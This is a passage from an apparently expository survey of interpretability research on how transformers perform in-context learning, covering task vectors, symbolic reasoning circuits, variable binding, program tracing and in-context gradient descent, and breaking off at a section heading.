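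Adding and subtracting these vectors sometimes produces a vector for a new task. To get a vector for "give the capital of the last country in the list", Todd and colleagues took the vector for the capital of the first country, added the vector for copying the last item, and subtracted the vector for copying the first. GPT-J scored 60% with this vector, compared with 32% when given ten examples of the task. This suggests that choosing an item and transforming it are partly separate operations that the interpreter can recombine. But with vectors built the same way, GPT-J scored only 7% on giving the antonym of the last word and 6% on translating it into French.

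In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) found that vectors mostly redirect abilities a model already has. Nadaf tested six models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and computed the vectors by subtracting average activations on prompts without examples from average activations on prompts with them. The test prompts named the task, as in "The opposite of X is". Accuracy with the vector correlated strongly with accuracy without it (0.72 to 0.87, depending on the model). With a vector, the models formed the past tense correctly 82–98% of the time, but reversed the letters of a word correctly only 3–39% of the time.

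### Tasks that one vector can't carry

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, found simple tasks that a model can do from examples but not from a task vector. Each combines a task with its reverse. For example, in "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", the model has to switch the case of each letter. The table gives Llama-7B's accuracy with ten examples per prompt.

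| Task | Vector, forward only | Vector, reverse only | Examples, both directions | Vector, both directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 91% | 99% | 100% | 55% |
| Present tense to "-ing" form | 95% | 97% | 80% | 41% |
| Singular to plural | 78% | 89% | 76% | 51% |
| English to French | 84% | 70% | 54% | 35% |

The letter-case result is the clearest because the model performed the task perfectly from examples. With the vector, it usually produced the right letter but not reliably in the right case. The translation result is harder to interpret because the model also performed poorly with the examples.

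Dong and colleagues propose that the failures occur because a task vector acts like a single example, blended from all the examples in the prompt. In a simplified transformer with linear attention, a single example with input a and output b makes the network apply the matrix W = baᵀ to the query, up to scale. Every output of W is a multiple of b. To work in both directions, W must satisfy Wx = y and Wy = x, so x and y must both be multiples of b. Then y = cx for some number c, and applying W again gives c² = 1, so W can only copy its input or reverse its sign.

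The two exceptions that Dong and colleagues found in Llama-7B, copying and antonyms, seem to fit. The vector scored 98% on copying and 73% on antonyms, compared with 100% and 83% from examples. A simpler explanation is that "copy" and "give the opposite" are the same instruction in both directions, whereas changing case requires the model to check which case the input has. Real transformers also aren't linear. A vector of 4,096 numbers has ample room for a signal that means "switch the case", and later layers could in principle respond to it by checking the input. The experiment shows that the extracted vector doesn't have this effect in Llama-7B. Since the model succeeds with the full prompt, it must be using information that this vector leaves out.

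Adding more vectors helped a little. On two-way tasks with four examples in the prompt, Llama-13B scored 67% without task vectors, 70% with a vector at the final arrow and 73% with one at every arrow. Models may also represent multi-step tasks in parts. *Internal Chain-of-Thought* (2025) averaged activations from prompts for composite tasks and inserted the averages into prompts for each component task. This usually improved performance on the components, though sometimes much more on one than the other.

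Unfamiliar tasks are another difficulty. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) tests whether a model's activations are combinations of the vectors for a set of familiar tasks, such as antonyms and translation into French. For the familiar tasks, the weight on the correct vector rose towards 1 as the number of examples in the prompt increased. For altered versions of those tasks, the activations lay largely outside the space that the vectors span, so a catalogue of known task vectors would be a poor guide to what the model is doing. The result doesn't show whether the model assembled a new procedure or used a stored one whose vector was missing from the catalogue.

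## Computing with symbols defined in the prompt

When a language model gives the opposite of "dark", it can rely on what it learned about that word in training, and the prompt may only have to select a stored task. Researchers can prevent this by using symbols with no fixed meaning. If the letter d stands for one thing in one prompt and something else in the next, the weights can't store facts about d, only rules for working with the definitions each prompt supplies.

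### Arithmetic with unknown letters

In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on symbols of this kind and worked out much of what the networks had learned. The symbols stand for elements of finite groups. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements to give an element of the set. The operation is associative, so (xy)z = x(yz). One element, the identity, leaves any element it is combined with unchanged, and each element has an inverse that combines with it to give the identity. For example, the hours 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a four-hour clock form a group under addition, where adding 3 and 2 gives 1 and the identity is 0.

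The training data used two kinds of groups, addition on clocks with 3 to 10 hours and the rotations and reflections of triangles, squares and pentagons. For each sequence, Todd and colleagues picked one or more of these groups, randomly assigned each element its own letter from an alphabet of 16, and wrote out 200 facts such as "dd=p". They trained their main network, which has four layers with eight attention heads each, to predict the next token.

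Suppose that in one sequence k, d, p and b stand for 0, 1, 2 and 3 on the four-hour clock, and the network receives

dd=p, db=k, bp=d, dp=

The answer is b because 1 + 2 = 3, but the sequence doesn't show that d is 1. We can still find the answer by elimination. If dx and dy were equal, combining both with the inverse of d would make x and y equal. So different letters after d must give different results, and dp can't be p (which is dd) or k (which is db). For the same reason, different letters before p must give different results, so dp can't be d (which is bp). Of the four letters in these facts, only b is left.

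With so few facts, the answer is still a guess, because the same three facts also hold on a five-hour clock where d, p, b and k stand for 1, 2, 4 and 0. On that clock the answer is 3, whose letter hasn't appeared yet. Elimination gives a certain answer once every element of the group has appeared.

Todd and colleagues call this rule closure-based cancellation. The closure is the set of letters known to belong to the same group, and cancellation is the law used to remove candidates from it. They also considered four other rules. The table gives an example of each, using the four-hour clock, and the network's accuracy on data designed to test it.

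| Rule | Example | 5 facts | 50 facts | 200 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copying | dp=b gives dp=b | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Commutative copying | pd=b gives dp=b | 92% | 98% | 99% |
| Identity recognition | kd=d gives kp=p | 94% | 99% | 98% |
| Closure-based cancellation | dd=p, db=k, bp=d give dp=b | 57% | 97% | 76% |
| Associativity | bb=p, db=k, kb=b give dp=b | 65% | 60% | 40% |

The associativity example works because dp = d(bb) = (db)b = kb = b.

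Special test data were needed because several rules often give the same answer. In ordinary sequences of 200 facts, copying alone can answer about 90% of queries. The commutative test therefore includes the reversed fact but never the exact one, and the identity, cancellation and associativity tests include neither. In the identity test, the query contains the identity, and an earlier fact shows which letter that is. The cancellation test includes the facts with the same left letter or the same right letter as the query. The associativity test includes a minimal set of facts that can be chained.

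The network did well on four of the rules, though its accuracy on cancellation fell in the longest prompts for unclear reasons. On associativity, it got only about 60% right with 50 facts. This figure may overstate how well it chains facts, since it could have narrowed the answer to a few letters by elimination.

### How the network carries out the rules

To find the heads responsible for copying, Todd and colleagues patched each head's output at the final "=" from a sequence where copying was possible into one where it wasn't. The average rise in the probability of the copied answer is the head's average indirect effect. For verbatim copying, this effect was 0.91 for head 3.6, in the last layer (they count from 0), and at most 0.08 for any other head. Head 3.6 works much like an induction head that matches two letters instead of one. It attends to the answer of the earlier fact and raises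 that letter's logit.

The same head handles commutative copying, with an average indirect effect of 0.48. If the exact fact is missing, it attends to the reversed one. This can fail because order matters for some rotations and reflections. On groups where order matters, head 3.6 still favoured the letter with its highest attention in 97% of cases, but that letter was correct in only 32.5%.

Identity recognition combines two opposite effects. Given "kp=", head 3.1 raises the logits of both k and p. Head 3.6 attends to earlier facts that show k is the identity, such as "kd=d", and lowers the logit of k, leaving p as the answer. In some other prompts, head 3.6 copies the answer instead.

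Todd and colleagues tested this account on queries that don't contain the identity. They found a direction in the last attention layer's output that separates identity queries from the rest, and pushed the activations along it. The network then answered with one of the two query letters 99.2% of the time, with nearly equal logits for both. When they also added a false fact in which the left letter acted as the identity, the network output the right letter 96.1% of the time. When the false fact was about the right letter instead, it output the left letter 79.6% of the time.

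For cancellation, head 3.2 puts about 74% of its attention on the answers of facts that share the query's left letter, and lowers their logits. Head 3.4 does the same for the right letter, with about 57% of its attention. In the example above, head 3.2 should lower the logits of p and k, and head 3.4 should lower that of d. Other heads contribute too, so Todd and colleagues also looked for a part of the last attention layer's output that carries the closure. They trained a 16-dimensional subspace so that patching it from one sequence into another would combine the first sequence's closure with the second's eliminations. With this patch, the network gave the expected answer 99.8% of the time. The result is less surprising because training selected the subspace for this effect, but the same training failed at most other places in the network.

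### How much the rules explain

Todd and colleagues wrote each rule as a short Python function, applied the rules in order and counted how many queries each could answer that the earlier ones had missed. On held-out sequences, where neither kind of copying is possible, identity recognition covered 28.7% of queries, cancellation another 39.1% and associativity another 16.9%, averaged over context lengths. The total is 84.7%, close to the network's accuracy of 87.3%.

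This match is looser than it seems, because the total counts associativity in full, although the network has only partly learned it and nobody has traced its mechanism. The two rules with a known mechanism cover 67.8% of queries, so more than a fifth of the network's held-out accuracy is still unexplained.

What the rules do explain, they explain for every choice of letters. *Names Don't Matter* (2026) defines a renaming as a function r that permutes the interchangeable tokens and leaves the others alone. Here the letters are interchangeable, while "=" and the comma are fixed. A network that treats its letters purely as symbols should satisfy

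network(r(s)) = r(network(s))

for every sequence s and every renaming r. Sixteen letters have about 21 trillion renamings, far too many to test. But the rule "find the fact with the same two letters and copy its answer" doesn't mention any particular letter, so if it describes the network correctly, it covers them all. An explanation of an interpreter should have this kind of generality, since it has to apply to programs that nobody has run yet.

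The network's behaviour on unfamiliar structures also suggests that it applies general rules. It did about as well on three new eight-element groups as on groups of that size from its training. Todd and colleagues also tested it on quasigroups, in which cancellation holds but associativity may not. Its overall held-out accuracy on quasigroups was at most 50%, but it reached 100% on queries that could be answered by cancellation alone.

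Slight evidence suggests that the letters aren't perfectly interchangeable. One letter never stood for the identity during training. A classifier that used the activations to predict whether a letter had been eliminated was 77% accurate for that letter and 81–87% for the others.

### Following a chain of variables

Programs also define symbols by assigning values to variables. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer on 17-line programs containing lines such as "b=8", "q=b" and "z=q". The network has to give the value of a variable named at the end of the program, such as z, by following up to four assignments and ignoring the irrelevant ones. It was over 99.9% accurate on new programs.

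To trace the value, Wu and colleagues changed the 8 to another digit and patched activations from the altered run into the original, one position and layer at a time. In many programs, the value moved along the chain through successive layers, from the "8" to the "b" in "q=b", then to the "q" in "z=q", and finally to the query. Head 8.3 took part in both the second and third steps, which suggests that the network reuses an operation across steps.

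But when the number was on the first line, the network usually sent it straight to the final position in an early layer. The network learned this shortcut early in training, when favouring numbers in the first lines gave 56% accuracy. It learned the general mechanism later but kept the shortcut, so it runs the same kind of program in two ways. The account is also incomplete for chains of four assignments, where patching could not trace the value past the second assignment.

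### From words to roles and back

Large language models have seen most words many times in training, but a task can make the words' meanings irrelevant. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama3-70B examples of a pattern made of arbitrary words, such as "lamp fish lamp, tree cup tree, ink shoe", which should continue with "ink". They call this pattern ABA. In ABB, the third word repeats the second. With two complete examples, the model got 95% right.

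They propose that three groups of attention heads work in sequence:

1. Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, look back from the third word of each example to its earlier occurrence. They record its role, A or B, based on where it first appeared.
2. Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, read the roles of the third words in the examples and predict the role that comes next. Here it is A.
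3. Retrieval heads, in later layers, find the word that has this role in the unfinished example, which is "ink".

To separate roles from words, Yang and colleagues used pairs of prompts like this one and "fish lamp lamp, cup tree tree, shoe ink". The second prompt follows ABB but has the same third words and the same answer, "ink". If patching from the second prompt into the first transferred only a word, the answer would still be "ink". If it transferred the role B, the answer should become "shoe", which is wrong for both prompts. Patching the first two groups of heads moved the logits towards "shoe". Removing the highest-scoring heads of any of the three groups quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero, while removing low-scoring heads from the same layers had little effect until almost all were gone.

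The outputs of the first two groups mostly reflect roles but still carry some information about the words, so the model may not treat all words alike.

Symbolic induction heads are mostly different from ordinary induction heads. Across all heads, the correlation between the scores for the two types was only 0.13. Symbolic induction scores had a correlation of 0.82 with function-vector scores, and Yang and colleagues conclude that symbolic induction heads and function-vector heads are essentially the same. However, they measured both of these scores by patching heads on ABA and ABB prompts, so some of the agreement is expected. The correlation doesn't show that function vectors for other tasks, such as translation, also come from induction over roles.

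Other networks solve the same task differently. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained transformers the size of GPT-2 Small on ABA and ABB patterns. The models developed symbol abstraction heads but neither of the other two groups of heads. They seem to hold the two candidate words in separate parts of the residual stream, and the rule determines which one they rotate into the part that determines the output.

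Li and Webb also measured how often replacing one role with the other in the activations made a network give the other rule's answer. When training used 100 different tokens and two rules, this happened 5% of the time when the network had first learned the task. With ten rules, it happened 95% of the time. The network with two rules still answered new prompts correctly, so good performance doesn't guarantee that a network represents roles. A network without attention reached 100% on the same measure when trained on 10,000 tokens, but Li and Webb don't know how.

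### Tracing short pieces of code

Models trained on ordinary text and code can also work out what a short program returns. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, studied this in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, using short Python programs whose answer is a single digit. At each layer, they tested whether a simple classifier could read the correct answer from the activation at the last position. They also moved that activation into a prompt that contained the question but not the code, and tested whether the model's remaining layers could produce the answer from it. On average, the classifier first succeeded 10.7 layers before the model did, a gap of about 38% of the network's depth.

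Sometimes the activation reached a usable form, but the model still gave the wrong answer. When Chen, Guo and colleagues put the earlier activation back at a later layer, the model got 47.8% of these cases right. This suggests that later layers can spoil a correct result. They used the correct answer to choose which activation to put back, so this isn't a method for fixing errors in practice.

They also compared programs containing a loop with versions that wrote out every repetition. For pairs where the two versions led to different internal results, they copied the outputs of two late feed-forward layers from the loop run into the run without the loop. This closed 82.6% of the gap in the correct answer's logit and corrected 13 of 70 wrong answers. Outputs from a random program closed 29.5% of the gap and corrected none. The experiment shows where the loop version gains its advantage, but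 these layers are close to the output and may carry little besides the finished answer, so it doesn't show whether the model works through the repetitions one by one.

#### Moving an operation between prompts

A correct answer in the activations is also weak evidence of what the model can do with it next. Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hidden APIs in Language Models* that identical answers can come from internal states that support different later computations. *Latent Assembly* (Chen, Zhang and Feng, 2026) tested this by moving intermediate results from one prompt to another.

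Their prompts contain a table of people with details such as job and city. In one prompt, the model has to pick the first person, Alice, and give her job, "doctor". In another, with a different table, it has to give Bob's city. The researchers took the activation that held the choice of person in the first prompt and inserted it into the second. The model then answered "Lima", which is Alice's city in the second table. The activation therefore carried a reference to a record, and the second prompt supplied the field and the value. The insertion changed the answer in this way every time in Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-4-12B, and 83% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B.

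Chen, Zhang and Feng then combined lookup, addition and comparison, which they had studied on separate tasks. The combined task was to decide whether a corrected sensor reading was above, below or equal to a threshold. They read the result of each operation from the activations of one run and wrote it into the next run. In Qwen, this chain was right 81% of the time, compared with 90% when they gave the comparison step the activations it would normally have. When they redirected the lookup to a different sensor, the final answer changed accordingly 99% of the time.

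The researchers' software ran each operation in this chain separately and passed the results from one to the next, so the model didn't put the chain together in a single pass. Qwen got 33% right when it had to answer directly, no better than guessing among the three possible answers, and 100% when it could write out its steps. The experiment is good evidence that the model has reusable operations with compatible inputs and outputs, but not that it normally combines them in this way.

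The details also vary between models. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking in large language models*, Oh and Demberg (2026) found that Gemma and Llama models both use a small circuit of attention heads to update which attribute belongs to which entity. In Gemma the information shows up clearly in both the heads' queries and their keys, while in Llama it is mainly in the keys.

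#### Longer programs and ordinary code

These studies of code and records cover short programs and a few operations, and most of the answers are a single token. Even within that range, in the experiments by Chen, Guo and colleagues, Qwen formed a usable answer and kept it to the end for 61% of programs with one function call but only 2.5% of those with three nested calls.

Ordinary code brings a further difficulty because names and familiar phrasing reveal much of what a variable does. Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, tested whether classifiers could identify a variable's role, such as accumulating a total or keeping the largest value so far, from the activations of five models. Giving the variables neutral names barely reduced the classifiers' performance. When the researchers edited the code so that a variable lost its role, the classifiers usually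 gave it a lower score, but they still labelled 68–71% of the edited variables as having the role. The researchers also pushed activations towards particular roles while models were writing code. This often changed the variables' roles but broke the program, and it was not clearly better than pushing in random directions at producing a new role in code that still passed its tests.

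## Gradient descent inside the forward pass

An interpreter can also fit a line to the numbers in a prompt. This is the reading of "1 gives 3, 4 gives 6, 5 gives" that leads to 7.9 instead of 7. Statisticians understand the algorithms for fitting well, so researchers can check whether a trained network does the same thing as one of them.

The candidate algorithm researchers have studied most is gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks. It starts with a guess at a model's parameters and repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that reduces the error fastest. In-context gradient descent would fit a small model to the prompt's data this way during a forward pass, while the network's own weights stay fixed.

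### One gradient step as one attention layer

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that one attention layer can carry out a gradient step exactly if it leaves out the softmax. Researchers call this linear attention. Suppose the prompt has N examples, each with an input vector xᵢ and a target yᵢ, and the small model predicts y = Wx. Its squared error is

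L(W) = (1/2N) Σ ‖Wxᵢ − yᵢ‖².

A gradient step with learning rate η changes W by −(η/N) Σ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢᵀ. Starting from W = 0, the result is

W = (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢᵀ,

and the prediction for a new input x_q is

Wx_q = (η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x_q).

An attention head without the softmax can compute this sum, because it weights each value by its raw score. If the keys are the xᵢ, the values are the yᵢ and the query is x_q, the head weights each yᵢ by xᵢ · x_q. The total is the prediction, apart from the constant factor η/N, which the head's learned weights can include.

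For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) with η = 0.4, W = 0.2 × (2×1 + 4×2) = 2, so a query of 3 gives 6. The head gets the same answer without computing W. Its scores are 1×3 = 3 and 2×3 = 6, so its output is 0.2 × (2×3 + 4×6) = 6.

The learning rate of 0.4 happens to suit these inputs. With the examples (1, 2) and (3, 6), it would give W = 0.2 × (2 + 18) = 4, twice the correct slope. Since η is part of the network's weights, a single value has to serve as a compromise across all the training prompts.

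In the full construction, each token holds a pair (x, y), with y = 0 for the query. The layer updates every token at once by subtracting the new prediction from its y. In the example, the targets 2 and 4 both become 0, and the query's 0 becomes −6, so the network must reverse the sign at the end. Each example now holds the error that remains after the step, so a second layer of the same kind takes a second gradient step.

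### Data that one step can't fit

Now take the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 2), with targets 1 and 2. The solution is W = (1, 1), but one step from zero gives

(η/2) × [1×(1, 0) + 2×(0, 2)] = (η/2) × (1, 4).

This is a multiple of (1, 4) for every learning rate. The longer input has too much influence because its length enters the sum twice, through the input and through the target. Several methods can correct this.

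With η = 0.8, one step gives (0.4, 1.6) and two steps give (0.64, 0.64), so each step shrinks the error to 60% of its previous size. Using a different rate in each layer can be faster. A step with η = 2 gives (1, 4), and a second with η = 0.5 gives exactly (1, 1).

**Preconditioning** multiplies the gradient by a matrix A, so that the step goes further in some directions than in others. With η = 1 the plain step gives (0.5, 2), and a matrix that doubles the first number and halves the second turns this into (1, 1). A head can do this without an extra layer by using xᵢᵀAx_q as its score. But A is then part of the weights, so it is the same for every prompt. If another prompt had the inputs (2, 0) and (0, 1), with targets 2 and 1, the same matrix would give (4, 0.25) instead of (1, 1).

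**Transforming the inputs.** Let X be the matrix whose columns are the example inputs. A layer can replace every input x, including the query, with x − γXXᵀx, where γ is a fixed number. With γ = 1/7, the input (1, 0) becomes (6/7, 0) and (0, 2) becomes (0, 6/7). The two inputs now have the same length, so one gradient step with a suitable learning rate fits the data exactly. The same γ works for (2, 0) and (0, 1), because the layer computes XXᵀ from the prompt.

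von Oswald and colleagues call gradient descent with this transformation GD++. One linear attention head can transform the inputs and take a gradient step at the same time.

### Comparing trained layers with the construction

To test whether training produces such weights, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random regression problems. Each problem had its own random W and ten examples, with ten numbers per input. They compared the trained layer with one whose weights they had set by hand to perform a gradient step at the learning rate that worked best on average.

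| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Weight matrices, after rescaling | They match the construction, visibly so when plotted |
| Predictions on 10,000 new problems | Almost the same |
| Sensitivity of the prediction to the query, which for a linear model is W itself | Almost the same |
| A layer whose weights are the average of the two | Same loss as either one |
| Larger or smaller inputs and targets than in training | Both layers get worse in the same way |
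| Applying the layer 50 times, with smaller steps | Loss falls equally fast for both |

The rescaling is necessary because multiplying the QK matrix by a number and dividing the OV matrix by the same number leaves a linear attention layer's output unchanged.

Matching predictions alone would be weak evidence that the trained layer does gradient descent. The interpolation test is harder to pass, because the average of two unrelated sets of weights usually performs badly. Gradient descent with a learning rate tuned to inputs between −1 and 1 overshoots on larger ones. The trained layer overshot too, and there is no particular reason to expect that from a layer that does regression some other way.

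The result depends on varied training data. When von Oswald and colleagues reused a fixed set of 128 problems throughout training, the layer did not match gradient descent, but with more than 2,048 problems the match was almost perfect.

We can read this small network's learning rule from its weights. They show that the layer compares inputs with inputs and retrieves targets, and they contain the learning rate and the starting value of W. In a stack of such layers, they also show that each layer passes on the errors yᵢ − Wxᵢ, which means the loss is squared error. The weights don't contain the slope of 2 from the first example above, because that depends on the prompt.

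### Looking for the fitted function in the activations

The construction's activations store the remaining errors rather than W, which is only implicit in how the prediction depends on the query. Another network might compute W and store it. In *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2023) looked for a stored W in standard transformers with softmax attention and feed-forward layers.

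They first compared the networks' predictions with those of known algorithms. On noiseless data with eight numbers per input, a 16-layer network closely matched least squares, which finds the W with the smallest squared error. This held even with fewer than eight examples, when many choices of W fit perfectly and least squares conventionally picks the smallest. When the researchers added noise to the targets, the network matched ridge regression, which penalises large values of W. The best-matching penalty was always the statistically optimal one for the amount of noise.

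A single-layer network was closest to one step of gradient descent, but it matched none of the candidate algorithms well. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched least squares.

Akyürek and colleagues then used probes, small models trained to predict a quantity from a network's activations. On problems with four numbers per input, they probed for the sum Σ yᵢxᵢ, which appears in the formula for a gradient step, and for the least-squares W. The sum became readable around layer 7 and W around layer 12, the order one would expect if the network used the sum to compute W. Probes for the sum did much worse on a control network that was trained with the same W in every problem and so could make predictions without learning W from the examples.

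A nonlinear probe worked better than a linear one for both quantities, so the network doesn't store them in the simple form that hand-built constructions use. The probes can't identify the algorithm, because gradient descent, ridge regression and least squares all use Σ yᵢxᵢ. A successful probe also doesn't show that later layers use the quantity it finds. A stronger test would be to change the stored W and check whether the prediction changes accordingly.

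### What the best preconditioner looks like

Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, worked out which weights minimise the training loss of a single linear attention layer. They assume that the inputs come from a normal distribution with variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on along its main directions. The best layer takes one preconditioned gradient step, and in direction i it multiplies the gradient by

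1 / [(1 + 1/n)λᵢ + (1/n) Σ λₖ],

where n is the number of examples in the prompt. Suppose there are two directions, with variances 1 and 4. With 100 examples the multipliers are 0.94 and 0.24, close to the inverse variances of 1 and 0.25. With two examples they fall to 0.25 and 0.12. The layer takes smaller steps because two examples are a poor guide to W, and it corrects less for the difference in variance. These weights therefore also record facts about the training prompts, namely how their inputs varied and how many examples they had. According to Ahn and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues later proved that training does reach this optimum.

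For deeper networks, Ahn and colleagues showed only that the training loss is essentially flat at certain weights that perform a series of preconditioned gradient descent steps, so training could settle there. They didn't show that these weights are the best possible or that training must find them, and they point out that the loss can be flat in several places.

Their experiments suggest that training does find them. They trained three-layer networks on inputs that varied up to sixteen times as much in some directions as in others. The learned matrices approached multiples of the inverse covariance, as the theory predicts, and the loss fell almost to zero. But the researchers had fixed most of the weights and trained only the preconditioners, so the networks couldn't have learned a completely different algorithm. When they also let each layer transform the inputs, the networks learned the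 kind of transformation used in GD++, and took larger steps in later layers.

### Deeper networks and Newton's method

The multi-layer networks trained by von Oswald and colleagues had no such restrictions. They generally did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer, but GD++ described them well. When a network applied one layer twice, averaging its weights with those of the construction still did not increase the loss. To describe a network with five distinct layers, GD++ needed a separate η and γ for each layer. It then matched the network's predictions almost perfectly, but averaging the weights usually increased the loss. The evidence for deeper networks therefore comes more from their behaviour than from their weights.

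Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* that transformers behave like Iterative Newton's Method, which is faster than gradient descent. The method refines an estimate of the inverse of XXᵀ, and each iteration squares the fraction of the error that remains. In the example with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 2), one gradient step at the best fixed rate leaves 60% of the error, and three more leave 13%. Three Newton iterations after that first step would instead leave 1.7%, which gradient descent takes eight steps in total to reach.

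Fu and colleagues found that the predictions from successive layers of a transformer closely matched successive Newton iterations, with each middle layer corresponding to about three iterations. Gradient descent would need exponentially more steps to match them. The transformers also handled data that varies much more in some directions than in others, on which gradient descent is slow. Fu and colleagues also prove that a transformer can carry out k Newton iterations with k layers plus a constant number.

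This is strong evidence against plain gradient descent in these networks, but less clearly evidence against GD++. Each GD++ layer computes XXᵀ from inputs that earlier layers have already transformed. In terms of the original inputs, the result is a polynomial whose degree triples with every layer, whereas a plain gradient step adds only two. GD++ can therefore also improve much faster than gradient descent, and it does so by correcting for XXᵀ, as Newton's method does, so speed alone can't distinguish GD++ from Newton's method.

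A match with Newton's method also doesn't show how a network implements it. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (2024) gives weights that let a transformer fit a logistic regression, a model that predicts one of two classes, using 13 layers per Newton step. Trained transformers approximated the method with fewer layers than that, so they can't have been using those weights.

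### Learning the rule behind a sequence

In all these experiments, researchers trained networks specifically to solve regression problems, so it is not very surprising that the networks learned regression algorithms. von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained networks only to predict the next element of a sequence, which is closer to how language models learn. In the simplest task, the elements are vectors that follow the rule

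sₜ₊₁ = W*sₜ + noise,

with a new random matrix W* for every sequence. To predict well, the network has to estimate W* from the sequence so far. It can do so by treating each vector as an input and the next one as its target.

#### Pairing the vectors

A gradient step needs each input and its target at the same position, but here they arrive at separate positions. In standard seven-layer transformers, the first attention layer brought them together. It attended to the current and previous positions whatever the vectors were, and a linear probe could recover the previous vector from its output almost perfectly. Probes for earlier vectors did much worse. In a harder task, each vector revealed only part of the state of the system that produced it, so the network needed several past vectors to predict the next one. In that task, probes could recover about four past vectors.

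The first layer does the same job as the previous-token head in an induction circuit. The difference comes in the next step:

| Mechanism | Prediction for sₜ₊₁ |
|---|---|
| Induction head | Σ sᵢ₊₁ softmax(β sᵢ · sₜ), with β large |
| One gradient step from zero | η Σ sᵢ₊₁ (sᵢ · sₜ) |

An induction head and a gradient step both compare the current vector with earlier ones and use what came after those earlier vectors. The induction head puts nearly all its weight on the best match, while the gradient step uses every earlier vector in proportion to its score, including negative scores.

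Von Oswald and colleagues tested which one the standard transformers resembled by replacing their softmax layers with linear attention, one layer at a time, after training each replacement to copy the original layer's outputs. Replacing any layer after the first barely affected the loss, provided the vectors were long enough. The replacements would have failed if those layers had been doing sharp lookups. Replacing the first layer increased the loss much more, as expected if that layer copies from one exact position.

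#### Evidence from weights and probes

The researchers also trained networks made only of linear attention on vectors that were already paired. With one layer, the trained weights matched a single gradient step almost exactly, including a learned starting value for the estimate of W*.

With six layers, the weights were still very regular, consisting mostly of blocks close to a multiple of the identity matrix. Keeping only those multiples reduced each head in each layer from 3,200 numbers to 16, and the compressed network performed almost the same as the original. But von Oswald and colleagues found the resulting formula hard to interpret and couldn't tell from it exactly which algorithm the network was running.

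They therefore turned to the activations. In theory, a deep network can first use several layers to approximate

(SSᵀ + I/λ)⁻¹sₜ,

where the columns of S are the earlier vectors and I/λ keeps the inverse stable. This is the current vector, preconditioned using data from the prompt, and one gradient step then gives the regularised least-squares prediction. Linear probes recovered this quantity more accurately in later layers and with longer sequences, both in the linear networks and in standard transformers.

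Probes for the next vector also improved with depth, but they would in almost any network that gradually computes a good prediction. The preconditioned vector is more specific evidence for the proposed algorithm. Networks with k attention layers also performed about as well as k steps of the theoretical algorithm. This agreement is more convincing because the researchers tuned the algorithm for its own accuracy, not to match the networks.

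#### A mistake the mechanism explains

After training the standard transformers on sequences, von Oswald and colleagues gave them ordinary regression problems in the form x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on. The transformers improved with more examples, but they did worse than proper regression because their first layer pairs every vector with the one before it. It therefore treats x₂ as the result of y₁.

This mechanism would fit 1 → 3 and 4 → 6 in the prompt "1 gives 3, 4 gives 6, 5 gives", but also 3 → 4 and 6 → 5. The extra pairs lower the least-squares slope from 27/17 to 69/62, and the answer from 7.9 to 5.6. The researchers ran least squares on overlapping pairs like these and got an error curve similar to the transformers'. Both curves rose slightly over the first few examples before falling, a pattern other researchers have seen in large language models. Adding a separator token between examples,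 with a vector trained for the purpose, improved the transformers' accuracy considerably.

### When training arrives at a gradient step

*On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions, a transformer trained to predict sequences learns to implement gradient descent. The proof covers one linear attention layer trained on noiseless sequences xₜ₊₁ = Wxₜ, with consecutive vectors already paired in the input. W is a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are complex numbers of size 1, so it rotates each coordinate without changing its size. Training starts with non-zero weights only on the diagonals of the blocks that the gradient-descent construction uses.

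If the coordinates of the first vector are independent and identically distributed with mean zero, and some technical conditions hold, training converges to weights that implement exactly one gradient descent step from zero. The proof covers the whole course of training, so it shows that training finds these weights, not only that they would be good ones.

The resulting predictions can still be poor, even when the network performs gradient descent as the theory describes. With a long context, the layer's output for coordinate j is the correct value multiplied by r|xⱼ|², where r is the learned rate. The output is correct only if |xⱼ|² = 1/r. When the first vector comes from a normal distribution with variance σ², the rate tends to 1/(5σ²) as training sequences get longer, and the average multiplier is 1/5. The rate is so low because a higher one would badly overshoot on the occasional large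 coordinate. If the first vector instead always has a single non-zero coordinate of size c, the rate 1/c² is right for every sequence and the predictions converge to the true values.

The condition fails when every sequence starts with the same vector of ones. Zheng and colleagues prove that the trained layer then doesn't perform plain gradient descent unless they block changes to the off-diagonal weights. In simulations, the relevant weight matrices became dense with strong diagonals, which they interpret as a form of preconditioned gradient descent. When the condition held and they started from random weights, the diagonal structure still appeared, but with a different learning rate for each coordinate.

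### Putting the softmax back

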